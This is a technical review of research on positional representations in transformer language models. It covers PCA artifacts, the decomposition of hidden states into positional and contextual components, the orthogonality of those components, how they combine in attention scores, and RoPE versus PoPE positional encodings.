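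PCA can produce waves from data that contain no cycles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks, in which a point moves in a new random direction at every step. They proved that for long walks in many dimensions, the point's coordinate along the k-th principal component is a cosine with k half-cycles. These are the waves in the table above. When they simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the predicted Lissajous curves almost perfectly.

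The random walk also looks low-dimensional, even though it uses a new direction at every step. Its k-th component explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third. Its stable rank is the reciprocal of the first fraction, about 1.64, which is lower than that of GPT-2's positional curve.

The low-frequency share has the same problem. If we compute the random walk's Gram matrix without scaling the vectors to length 1, the slowest wave accounts for about 92 percent of the matrix's squared size and the slowest three for over 99 percent. Song and Zhong do scale the vectors, so these figures are not directly comparable with their 95.4 percent for GPT-2. Still, a high share rules out unrelated vectors but not a random walk.

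Statisticians have long known about these shapes. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives, which form a horseshoe when plotted with a related method. The paper shows that such patterns arise when the data have a hidden order but the similarities are informative only for nearby points. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses the same problem in neuroscience, where PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth in time or space. It warns that plotting the strongest components against one another often produces shapes that look meaningful.

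The effect requires similarity to last over a good part of the sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks with a pull towards a central point, which gradually removes the influence of earlier positions. The Lissajous curves remained when the pull was weak, but 1,000-step walks no longer produced recognisable curves when the pull was strong enough to remove that influence within about ten steps.

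GPT-2's positional components do vary smoothly. The Gram matrix compares the vectors directly, without PCA, and its entries change gradually. The objection applies to inferring a spiral from this smoothness. When similarity fades gradually with distance, we should expect PCA to produce U shapes and twisted curves, so the plot adds little information. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses PCA to follow models through training, similarly cautions that turning points in its own plots may mean nothing unless other evidence supports them.

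Sampling error can produce a spiral too. In a text that drifts slowly from one subject to another, the contextual remainders at positions 200 and 201 are similar. Averages over a limited number of texts therefore err in similar directions at neighbouring positions. The error forms a smooth curve, and PCA will find waves in it. With 6,400 texts this error is probably small beside GPT-2's positional component, but it could matter where that component is weak. The split-half check described earlier would detect it, because the error would form unrelated curves in the two halves.

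Two observations would help distinguish the spiral from one produced by a random walk. Consecutive steps on a smooth curve point in almost the same direction, whereas those in a high-dimensional random walk are nearly at right angles. A random walk also produces one component with half a cycle, one with a full cycle, and so on, so it would not easily explain two strong components that share a frequency and complete several cycles together, as in a regular helix.

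### Testing a spiral by intervention

A more demanding test is to change the hidden states and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the proposed shape predicts. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) does this for the position of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It compares an "onion" account, in which position changes only the length of a phoneme's vector, with a spiral account, in which position also rotates the vector. Interventions based on the spiral were more accurate (0.62 against 0.57, and 0.72 against 0.63 after fine-tuning). The spiral account had fewer parameters, so extra flexibility does not explain its lead. Most of the advantage came at late positions, where the shrinking vectors are hard to tell apart by length alone.

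This is much stronger evidence for a spiral than a plot would be. But the spiral here describes how position changes the vector for a particular phoneme, and an average over many phonemes need not show it. The result supports the testing method more than it supports Song and Zhong's curve.

Interventions can also show that a clear shape in a plot is a poor guide to causal effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) averages the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, by character position. The model can use this position to predict where a line should break. In the early layers, the averages lie along a line that is compressed at one end, and the positions are barely distinct. The averages form a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, and the curve becomes more irregular by layer 26. But the subspace that contains the character count has a stronger causal effect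 in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral appears. The paper still searches for character-count features in the later layers, partly because of the clear shape.

### Unfamiliar text and random tokens

To check whether the curve depends on the choice of texts, Song and Zhong repeated their measurements on text unlike the models' training data and on sequences of random tokens, and found that the smooth, low-rank structure persisted.

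The random tokens have no typical openings and no topic that becomes clearer, so neither can explain the curve. The causal mask still could, because it lets later tokens average over more earlier tokens, whatever those are.

For GPT-2 and BERT, some persistence of the curve is unsurprising, because both models add the same stored positional embeddings whatever the input text is. The result shows that the curve persists when the content is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show why training made the curve smooth.

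### The addition task

Song and Zhong approached that question by training transformers on addition instead of language. The models were over 99 percent accurate on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but failed on shorter ones. Their positional components did not form a smooth curve, and low frequencies accounted for only about half of the Gram matrix, compared with well over 90 percent in GPT-2. These results held for models with either absolute or rotary positional embeddings.

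The exact share depends on sequence length. Ten frequencies are about 2 percent of those available for 500 positions but a third of those available for 30, so a given share is weaker evidence of smoothness for short inputs. Arithmetic problems are usually much shorter than GPT-2's 512-token texts, so a share of only one half suggests an even less smooth curve.

The experiment shows that a transformer doesn't automatically develop a smooth positional curve and can perform a task almost perfectly without one. It is also evidence against the idea that the averaging method itself creates smoothness, since the same method found much less of it here.

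The nature of the task may explain this. In "345+678", with one token per character, the model has to match the 5 with the 8, exactly four tokens later. Matching it with the adjacent 7 would give a wrong answer, so similar vectors for neighbouring positions could be a handicap. In ordinary prose, approximate distance is often enough, because a word three tokens back is usually about as relevant as one four tokens back. A model that treats the two positions alike can apply what it learns about one to the other. This fits Song and Zhong's view that smoothness benefits transformers trained on language.

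It is less clear that the rough curve causes the failure on shorter numbers. In "45+78", the matching digits are three tokens apart instead of four. A model that had learned to look exactly four tokens away would fail on this sum even if its positional components were smooth. Both the rough curve and the failure could come from training on a narrow range of lengths, where a fixed-distance rule works.

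Language and addition also differ in vocabulary, sequence length and how predictable the next token is, and any of these could affect the curve. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same addition problems, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring positional vectors in only one, and compare them on shorter numbers. Conversely, forcing a language model to use a rough positional code would test whether smoothness helps with text or merely accompanies it.

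## Near-orthogonality of position and content

Song and Zhong report that the positional components are nearly orthogonal to the context means, a property they call incoherence. If so, position and content mostly occupy different directions in the hidden state, and attention could in principle respond to one while largely ignoring the other.

### Uncorrelated terms and perpendicular directions

"Orthogonal" has two meanings here. In statistics, it can mean that two sets of terms are uncorrelated over the data. The decomposition guarantees this for the positional components and context means, by the same cancellation that removed the cross terms from the covariance. In geometry, it means that two vectors are at right angles, and researchers have to measure whether this holds.

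In the altered worked example, the positional and contextual terms are perfectly uncorrelated but not orthogonal. The vectors pos(3) = (1, 1) and ctx(A) = (0, 0.5) have an inner product of 0.5 and lengths of about 1.41 and 0.5, so their cosine is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. For context B the cosine is −0.71. At position 2, pos(2) = (0, −0.5) points in exactly the opposite direction to ctx(A), so their cosine is −1. The average absolute cosine over all six pairs is 0.72.

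### The measured cosines

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, so a small cosine means little without a baseline. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its average absolute value is about

√(2 / (πd))

which is 0.029 for 768 dimensions and 0.012 for 4,096. The table compares this baseline with Song and Zhong's averages for web pages (OpenWebText), Wikipedia articles (WikiText) and code (GitHub). The standard deviations describe variation between layers.

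| Model | Text | Cosine (standard deviation) | Random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 0.051 (0.05) | 0.029 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | 0.039 (0.04) | 0.029 | 1.4 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 0.046 (0.05) | 0.029 | 1.6 |
| BERT | WikiText | 0.043 (0.04) | 0.029 | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 0.158 (0.23) | 0.025 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM | WikiText | 0.148 (0.23) | 0.025 | 5.9 |
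| Llama 2 | OpenWebText | 0.190 (0.24) | 0.012 | 15 |
| Llama 2 | WikiText | 0.316 (0.27) | 0.012 | 25 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub | 0.189 (0.20) | 0.012 | 15 |

The positional and contextual components are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT, where their cosines correspond to angles of 87 to 88 degrees and are less than twice the random value. BLOOM is a borderline case, at about 81 degrees. The components are not nearly orthogonal in Llama 2. Its angles of 72 to 79 degrees correspond to cosines of 0.32 to 0.19, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would practically never have a cosine of even 0.19. Song and Zhong's abstract claims near-orthogonality for popular transformers in general, which is broader than these figures support.

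The cosines for BLOOM and Llama 2 probably vary widely between layers. BLOOM's standard deviation is larger than its average, so a minority of layers must have much higher cosines than the rest. For example, if nine layers in ten had a cosine of 0.08 and the tenth had 0.85, the average would be 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.23. Most of BLOOM's layers could therefore be closer to orthogonal than the average.

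Song and Zhong call these figures averages in their table caption, but later define them in the text as the largest absolute cosine over all positions and contexts. Only the average is plausible. Among 6,400 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine with even a single positional component would be about 0.14, nearly three times GPT-2's 0.05. The average must also use absolute values, because the context means sum to zero, so their signed inner products with any positional component cancel.

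The reported random baseline is about 0.1, more than three times the average for random directions in 768 dimensions and eight times the average in 4,096. It is close to the largest of a hundred random cosines in 768 dimensions, so it may belong with the other definition. GPT-2 and BERT appear more orthogonal than chance against the 0.1 baseline, but slightly less orthogonal than chance against the calculated average. The values for BLOOM and Llama 2 exceed both baselines.

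Neither baseline is entirely suitable for a trained model, because hidden states don't spread evenly over their dimensions. If they varied equally along only 64 directions, unrelated vectors would have an average absolute cosine of 0.1 even in a space of 768 dimensions. A better comparison would use random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states. It might show that position and content in GPT-2 are closer to orthogonal than expected by chance. A cosine of 0.05 on its own is not evidence that training separated them, since unrelated directions would be at least as close to orthogonal.

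### What counts as content

The test compares position with context means. To see what these contain, Song and Zhong took 32 sequences from each of four OpenWebText documents. In GPT-2, the table of cosines between the 128 context means shows four clear blocks, one for each document. In BLOOM and Llama 2, the blocks become clearer in later layers. The average cosines on OpenWebText are:

| Model | Same document | Different documents |
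|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The separation is much weaker for Llama 2 on WikiText, where the averages are 0.60 and 0.47. Song and Zhong interpret the clusters as topics, but sequences from one document also share vocabulary, style and formatting, and comparing four documents doesn't show which of these produces the clusters. Context means from the same document point in similar directions, so even with thousands of contexts, there are fewer independent tests of orthogonality than contexts.

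Averaging over a sequence removes most of what is specific to individual tokens. In a sequence of 512 unrelated tokens, the context mean would be about 4 percent (1/√512) as long as a typical contextual remainder. Real texts stay on a subject, so their context means are longer, but the effects of particular tokens still go into the interaction term, which Song and Zhong acknowledge is not negligible. The incoherence figures therefore don't show whether position is orthogonal to token identity, which is a large part of what most people call content.

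A similar decomposition suggests that this omission could matter. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the hidden states of words into a class effect, an item effect and an interaction. The class and item effects were nearly orthogonal, though their tiny overlap was larger than for random subspaces. Across language models of different sizes, the interaction's overlap with these two effects was 3.5 to 11.2 times the level expected by chance, and the ratio increased with the width of the model. None of these effects is position, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that two sets of averages can be nearly orthogonal while the interaction overlaps with both.

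*Everyone Was Right* also divides each entry of the hidden state by its standard deviation before the split, because a few entries are so large and variable that they would dominate the result. Such entries can also dominate a cosine. If two unrelated vectors have 4,096 entries of typical size 1, setting the same entry to 64 in both raises their cosine to about 0.5. Song and Zhong's formula does not rescale the entries, so a handful of them could account for much of the overlap in BLOOM and Llama 2.

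### Whether a subspace can separate position from content

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, argue that completely separating position from content is almost impossible. They observe that absolute positional embeddings are not orthogonal to word embeddings, though they report no cosine similarity, and conclude that no division of the space into subspaces can fully separate the two.

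Position and content can be separated exactly even when their directions aren't orthogonal. Suppose every hidden state has the form a(1, 1) + b(0, 1), where a depends on position and b on content. The two directions have a cosine of 0.71, but we can still recover both numbers exactly, because the first entry is a and the second entry minus the first is b. Exact separation fails when the directions used for position can also be built by combining directions used for content. This is very likely in GPT-2, whose roughly 50,000 token embeddings share only 768 dimensions and can easily span all of them. Gu and colleagues' conclusion is therefore probably right for GPT-2, but because of this overlap rather than non-orthogonality alone.

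GPT-2's positional components lie mostly within about 12 dimensions. A random vector would have on average 12/768, or 1.6 percent, of its squared length in those dimensions. If a context mean had a cosine of 0.05 with each of 12 perpendicular directions spanning them, the share would be 3 percent. Deleting these dimensions would then remove most of the average positional signal but little of the context mean. It could remove more of the information about token identity, which the measured cosines don't cover.

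The mean decomposition subtracts a known vector from each hidden state, so it doesn't require position and content to be orthogonal. For a token at position 3, we subtract pos(3), whatever its direction. Orthogonality is useful when the position isn't known in advance, as with a weight matrix inside the model, where the same matrix acts on the hidden states at every position. If position and content were orthogonal, a fixed matrix could extract the positional part by projecting onto its subspace, with no interference from content.

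Gu and colleagues give a second reason for pessimism. They describe absolute position as a curve in a high-dimensional space, and argue that extracting it requires solving for the exact mapping from positions to vectors, which is generally impossible. Averaging avoids this problem by estimating one vector per position without a formula for the curve, but it misses position effects that vary with the content.

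In their theory, Gu and colleagues also treat each token's vector as the sum of a content component and a position component. They tested this with a six-layer transformer that had absolute positional embeddings and learned to judge the distance between two trigger words. Removing the positional vectors from its hidden states consistently reduced accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length. So an additive split can identify vectors that matter to a model's performance, even if it doesn't completely separate position from content.

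### Position features found without labels

Song and Zhong's method uses the known position of every token. A sparse autoencoder is trained without position labels, so we can use one to check whether position and content also separate without this information. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, selected from a dictionary of thousands.

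Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, studied a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for layer 0 of GPT-2. Activations at this layer are just the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so they could calculate how strongly each feature responds to every combination of token and position. About 50 features responded to position, and these were almost entirely distinct from the features that responded to tokens. The first few positions had their own features, and each of the other positional features covered a range of positions.

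This is only weak support for separability. Position and content are separate at layer 0 by design, and Chughtai and Lau do not expect the result to hold in later layers, where attention mixes them. Distinct features also don't have to be orthogonal.

The autoencoder was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and its errors on longer texts show that the separation was imperfect even at layer 0. Beyond that length, positional features responded as if the tokens were much earlier in the text, and token features became unreliable too. For example, one token feature that should respond to arrows such as "->" also responded to the word piece "leep". If the directions that detect tokens had been orthogonal to every positional embedding, an unfamiliar position could not have caused such errors.

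*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, covers all 12 layers of GPT-2. In most layers, the average activation of the autoencoder's features rises and falls about twice over the sequence, and in layers 1 to 3 about four times. Zeroing or shuffling the positional embeddings removes the pattern, so position still affects the features after layer 0. But an average over all features can't show whether some respond only to position, and the author calls the proposed link to distinct position features speculative.

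A different method gives better evidence of separation. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the hidden-state space into perpendicular subspaces. Their algorithm rotates the space until each hidden state has a close neighbour within every subspace, and merges subspaces that still share a lot of information. From the hidden states after GPT-2's fifth layer, it produced 11 subspaces, one of which groups tokens by position. In this 32-dimensional subspace, the nearest neighbours of a token at about position 118 came from similar positions in other texts. Other subspaces mainly reflect the current token, the previous token or the topic.

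This suggests that position remains largely separable from both token identity and topic after several layers of attention. However, the algorithm forces the subspaces to be orthogonal, so it can't test whether the model's own directions are exactly orthogonal. It also starts from blocks of 32 dimensions, and the positional signal may occupy fewer. Huang and Hahn interpreted the subspaces by inspecting examples, which could miss weaker traces of position in the non-positional ones.

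In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found position features in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with rotary embeddings. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they looked for feature directions along which the hidden state changed with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Features for position in the whole text appeared throughout the layers, while those for sentences and paragraphs were most common before layer 10. A feature counted as positional if its rank correlation with distance was above 0.4 in absolute value, so the same direction could also carry a good deal of other information. Many of the sentence and paragraph features would also barely show up in Song and Zhong's averages, for the reason Gibson gives.

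## How the two components combine in attention scores

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both come from hidden states that mix position with content. Multiplying out the product separates their contributions. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the score is

score(i, j) = h(c,i)ᵀ W h(c,j)

where W combines the head's query matrix, key matrix and scaling factor. If we leave out the global mean for the moment, each hidden state is a positional component plus a contextual remainder, and the product has four terms:

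| Term | Formula | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position–position | pos(i)ᵀ W pos(j) | Favours keys close to the query |
| Position–content | pos(i)ᵀ W cvec(c,j) | Favours different words late in a text than early on |
| Content–position | cvec(c,i)ᵀ W pos(j) | Directs a closing bracket's attention further back than a comma's |
| Content–content | cvec(c,i)ᵀ W cvec(c,j) | Matches related words wherever they are |

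Including the global mean adds five more terms. Three have μ on the key's side, so for a given query they add the same amount to every key's score and don't change the softmax weights. The other two, μᵀ W pos(j) and μᵀ W cvec(c,j), depend only on the key, so they raise or lower the scores of certain positions and words for every query.

In a small example, each hidden state is (position | content), with two entries in each part. The query is (1, 0 | 1, 0). One key, (0.9, 0.4 | 0, 1), is near the query but has a different token. The other, (−1, 0 | 1, 0), is far from the query but has the same token. W is diagonal, with one weight for the position entries and another for the content entries, so the two mixed terms (position–content and content–position) are zero.

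| Key | Position product | Content product | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, different token | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Distant, same token | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

When position has the larger weight, softmax gives the nearby key 99.9 percent of the attention. Swapping the weights, so that context has the larger one, gives the distant key 89 percent. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so two heads in one layer can use the same vectors, one attending mainly by position and the other mainly by context.

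### Layer normalisation and an exact split for GPT-2

In a real model, layer normalisation comes between the hidden state and W. We can fold its learned weights into W, but not its division step. Gibson points out that this division makes the strength of the positional signal depend on a token's content. In the example, the nearby key has a length of 1.40, and scaling it to length 1 would reduce its score under the position-heavy weights from 3.6 to about 2.6. If its content were (0, 3) instead of (0, 1), the scaled score would be only 1.1, although the content would match the query equally well.

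*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) studies how normalisation affects semantic subspaces, which are independent parts of the hidden state that can each fully determine where a head attends. Position is one example, because a head can use it to find the previous token. Normalisation divides all these parts by the same number, which makes them less independent even if they are orthogonal.

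One solution is to compute the means from the normalised vectors, because W acts on these. The split is then exact, but the positional component no longer describes the residual stream. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses another solution for the first attention layer of GPT-2. It takes the token and positional embeddings from the model's tables and keeps the divisor in the formula. This gives the four terms above, each divided by the normalising factors of both tokens, plus two terms that depend only on the key and come from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries.

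Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the two heads they show, the two terms that mix position and content contributed relatively little. The two purely positional terms, matching between tokens, and a general preference for certain tokens all mattered more. Position and content therefore act largely separately in these heads, but we would most expect this in the first layer, where no earlier attention has mixed them.

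The layer normalisation divisor also complicates the separation of the two components less than it could. The average covariance between positional and token embeddings is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding, so the squared divisor is roughly a positional part plus a token part. The positional part is almost constant except at the first and last positions. Gibson similarly found that the lengths of GPT-2's positional embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, and suggests this stability may help the model limit the effects of layer normalisation.

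The first position is an exception because its embedding has a very high variance and its positional score before normalisation is negative. Normalisation divides this score by a large number, which brings it closer to zero and leaves the first token with an unusually high score. Kamoda and colleagues propose that this is how the first token becomes an attention sink in GPT-2. In longer texts, the scores of nearby tokens can exceed the first token's score.

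### From a smooth curve to local attention

Song and Zhong applied the four-term split to the heads of GPT-2 and found that the position–position term drives attention to neighbouring tokens. In over 43 percent of heads, or about 62 of 144, this term peaks at the current token for more than 80 percent of positions.

They connect this to the smoothness of the positional curve. Moving from one key to the next changes the position–position term by

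pos(i)ᵀ W [pos(j+1) − pos(j)]

which is small when neighbouring positional components are nearly the same. A term that peaks at the current token must therefore also be high for the tokens around it. If the term is 10 times the cosine between two positional components, for instance, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.99 gets about 90 percent as much weight as the current token. A token further away, with a cosine of 0.5, gets less than 1 percent as much. With unrelated positional vectors, a head could attend strongly to one position and hardly at all to the one beside it.

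Smoothness explains why the peak is wide, but not why it falls on the current token. The peak falls there only if W preserves the similarities between positions, for example by multiplying every positional direction by the same positive number. A matrix that rotated the positional curve could move the peak elsewhere while keeping it broad. Smoothness also makes it harder for a head to attend to exactly the previous token, because W must then magnify the small differences between neighbouring positions.

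The first layer of GPT-2 has a second source of local attention. Kamoda and colleagues found that a positional term that depends only on the key rises steadily with the key's position. The causal mask hides all later tokens, so the highest available value is always at or near the current token. The position–position term oscillates but is also high for nearby keys. After softmax, the sum of the two terms concentrates attention on nearby tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears. Song and Zhong's 43 percent figure is based only on position–position terms, so it may exclude heads whose local attention comes from a rising key term.

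Kamoda and colleagues compared these predictions with GPT-2's attention on OpenWebText for queries at position 500. Head 7 attended to the nearest tokens, much as its positional terms predicted. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token itself, because its content–content term gives identical tokens such high scores that they outweigh the positional terms. A positional peak therefore shows where a head would attend if all tokens were equally relevant, which can differ from where it actually attends.

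### Content matching and induction heads

The content–content term can match tokens in several ways. Head 7 links the pieces of split words. When the current piece is "iens", the highest-scoring piece in GPT-2's vocabulary is "sap" (as in "sapiens"), followed by "Al" ("Aliens"). Kamoda and colleagues tested how well this term picks out common pairs of tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88, the highest in the layer, and head 1 scored 0.40. Head 1 matches repeated tokens, and common pairs seldom consist of the same token twice.

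Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a text contains "Mira Voss" and later "Mira", an induction head at the second "Mira" attends to "Voss", which raises the probability that the model predicts "Voss" again. This takes two steps. A head in an earlier layer attends from "Voss" to the token before it and adds information about "Mira" to the hidden state of "Voss". The induction head's query, which represents the current token "Mira", then matches this information in the key of "Voss".

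Song and Zhong found that content–content terms drive this matching in GPT-2, which makes sense because the earlier occurrence could be at any distance. The preceding step, finding the previous token, depends mainly on position. The mechanism therefore combines a largely positional head with a largely contextual one. The information that "Voss" follows "Mira" concerns a single token, so it belongs to the interaction term, which Song and Zhong's incoherence figures leave out.

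Ordinary attention plots can make a head that attends by position alone look like an induction head. A common test for induction heads repeats a block of random tokens. If the block is 50 tokens long, the correct target is always 49 places back, so a head that always attended 49 places back would look exactly like an induction head. Splitting the scores would reveal the difference, because that head's scores would come from the position–position term.

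### The structure of the weights

Song and Zhong describe W in trained GPT-2 heads as approximately a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one:

W ≈ V L Vᵀ + D

The columns of V are the few main directions of the positional curve, and the small matrix L sets how a head compares positions along them. The D term multiplies each entry of the query's hidden state by the same entry of the key's, then sums these products, weighted by the entries of D. If the entries of D are positive, keys with content similar to the query's get high scores. The worked example has this form, with extra weight on the positional entries.

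The formula can't be exact with a full diagonal. Each key in GPT-2 has 64 entries, so W has a rank of at most 64, whereas a diagonal matrix with 768 non-zero entries has rank 768. A matrix of rank 64 can still show a bright diagonal when plotted, even if most of its total squared size lies off the diagonal. For example, if it projects onto 64 random directions, its diagonal entries are about 0.083 and its other entries are typically about 0.010 in magnitude, but there are so many other entries that the diagonal accounts for only about 8 percent of the total squared size.

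The formula also fits some heads better than others. Head 1 gives high scores to identical tokens, as expected from a positive diagonal. Head 7 matches "iens" with "sap", which requires weights that connect different directions.

### When the attention kernel factorises

Song and Zhong use the term "attention kernel" for the exponentiated score before softmax divides it by the total. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so splitting the score into four terms splits the kernel into four factors, whether or not position and content are orthogonal.

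Their Theorem 2 makes a stronger claim about the weights. It divides W into four parts, one for each combination of position and content. Near-orthogonality then makes each factor depend almost entirely on its own part:

K(W) ≈ K(W_pp) × K(W_pc) × K(W_cp) × K(W_cc)

Here K(W_pp) is the kernel computed from the two positional components using only the position–position weights, and the other factors are defined the same way. If this factorization holds, training can change how a head responds to distance without changing how it matches words.

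The theorem assumes that positional and contextual vectors are nearly orthogonal and that each part of W is built from vectors of the appropriate type. These combinations must also be limited in size, or many small overlaps could add up to a large error. The exponential makes this requirement demanding. Suppose W_pp contains a single product of two positional directions with a weight of 10, and that the content vectors have length 1 and a cosine of ε with both directions. The stray score is 10ε when one of the two vectors is content and 10ε² when both are:

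| Cosine ε | Unwanted factor, one content vector | Unwanted factor, two content vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (GPT-2's average) | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 0.16 (BLOOM's average) | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Even a cosine of 0.05 can change an attention weight by more than half before normalisation if the matrix has a large norm. The theorem shows how near-orthogonality could keep a head's functions separate, but the measured cosines cover only context means and don't establish that the theorem's assumptions hold for GPT-2's weights and tokens.

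### Attention scores in rotary models

A rotary model turns the query and key before multiplying them, so the matrix between the two hidden states changes with distance:

score(i, j) = h(c,i)ᵀ W(i − j) h(c,j)

The score still splits into four terms, but all four depend on distance, including the content–content term. Gu and colleagues describe this as a distance pattern that multiplies the four terms. Learned positional embeddings and ALiBi add positional terms instead.

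For one pair of entries, let |q| and |k| be the lengths of the query and key, φ_q and φ_k their angles before rotation, d the distance between the tokens, and θ the rotation per position. The pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(dθ + φ_q − φ_k)

The contribution is highest when dθ equals φ_k − φ_q. Both angles come from the hidden states, so a token's content can change the distance at which it gets the highest score. With a rotation of 90 degrees per position and a query of (1, 0), two keys score as follows:

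| Key | Distance 0 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

These scores cannot be the sum of a distance term and a content term, because A's score would then exceed B's by the same amount at both distances.

**How additive trained models are.** Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, tested whether trained rotary models use this freedom. They scored the query of a document's last token against every key at every distance, including distances where the key doesn't occur. They then approximated this table of scores as the sum of a distance term and a key term, using row and column averages much as Song and Zhong do with hidden states. In a Llama 3.2 model, the approximation's correlation with the real scores averaged 0.947 and ranged from 0.914 to 0.967.

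A correlation of 0.947 corresponds to about 90 percent of the variance. The remaining 10 percent can still matter, because softmax magnifies differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 3, the typical error is about 1, which changes a token's weight relative to another by a factor of about 2.6. The fit also allows each query its own distance curve and its own ranking of keys:

score ≈ f(query, distance) + g(query, key)

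The query's content can therefore still affect how strongly a head favours nearby tokens. The approximation leaves out any interaction between distance and the key's content.

Han and Ji argue that this pattern is learned, because an untrained model had a correlation of only 0.028. But that figure comes from a cruder fit, which uses the real scores for all queries together and adds one term each for distance, query and key. The trained model scored 0.865 on the same fit, so 0.028 should be compared with 0.865 rather than 0.947. The difference is still good evidence that training matters.

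An untrained model would probably do much better on the finer fit. In Llama 3 models, more than a third of the pairs turn by less than one radian over 4,096 tokens. For a fixed query, their contributions barely change with distance, so the key term can capture them almost completely. If all pairs contributed equally, this alone would give a correlation of about 0.6. The improvement from training would still be large, but smaller than the gap between the two headline numbers.

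Han and Ji also offer a mechanism. They found that a few slowly rotating pairs dominate the scores, and that the keys in these pairs are long and nearly the same for all tokens. We can write such a key as an average k̄ plus a small deviation δ. With R(d) for the rotation at distance d, the pair's score is

qᵀ R(d) k̄ + qᵀ R(d) δ

The average is the same for every key, so the first part depends only on the query and the distance. In the second part, the rotation is small enough to nearly ignore, which leaves the content term qᵀδ. The error from ignoring it is the product of a small rotation and a small deviation. Han and Ji prove that the scores become additive in the limit where such pairs dominate completely, and scores computed from the formulas in their proof have a correlation of 0.959 with the real scores.

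They use additivity to explain why language models tolerate disturbed word order. When they shuffled 5 percent of the words over distances of up to five tokens, accuracy on questions about scientific papers fell only from 42.5 to 42.3 percent. With half the words shuffled, it fell to 37.4 percent. These results fit their account but are weak evidence for it, since a model with entangled scores might also answer correctly when most of the text is intact.

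In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue that the content-dependent angles in RoPE harm performance. Their alternative, PoPE, converts each entry of a query or key into a positive length and sets its angle from position alone. Each frequency can also have a learned offset shared by all tokens. Content can then change the strength of a contribution to the attention score, but not the distance at which that contribution peaks.

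One experiment compared RoPE and PoPE on a task that requires a model to find one character and then count a given number of places to the left or right. For example, the character two places to the left of U in QRSTUV is S. Accuracy averaged 11 percent with RoPE and 95 percent with PoPE over three training runs. The model has to retrieve whatever character is at the right place, so any effect of that character's identity on the preferred distance makes the task harder. This is strong evidence that RoPE can make such a rule hard to learn, although it doesn't show that a large pretrained model with RoPE would fail at the task.

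The differences on ordinary text are much smaller. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on OpenWebText:

| Parameters | Perplexity, RoPE | Perplexity, PoPE | Average accuracy on six tasks, RoPE | Average accuracy on six tasks, PoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 21.55 | 21.33 | 45.33% | 46.19% |
| 253M | 18.88 | 18.55 | 48.76% | 48.78% |
| 774M | 15.85 | 15.45 | 51.80% | 52.46% |

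The reduction in perplexity grows from 1 percent in the smallest model to 2.5 percent in the largest. The results on the six tasks are less consistent. The smallest model's entire gain comes from a test on children's books, and RoPE does slightly better on average across the other five. The largest model does better with PoPE on all six. PoPE also has lower losses on piano music, Bach chorales and the human genome.

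Entanglement may not explain all of the improvement on text. PoPE uses softplus, a smooth function, to make the lengths positive. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, perplexity was 21.55 in the smallest model and 18.90 in the middle one, about the same as with RoPE. The ReLU version also prevents content from shifting the preferred distance, so separating content from position was not enough to produce a gain. PoPE also differs from RoPE in having twice as many frequencies.

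PoPE's advantage is clearer on long texts. After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the PoPE models remained stable on books at lengths of up to 10,240 tokens without further training, while the RoPE models deteriorated badly. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the deterioration to content-dependent angles in RoPE's slowest-rotating pairs, whose effects appear only at distances the model never encountered in training.

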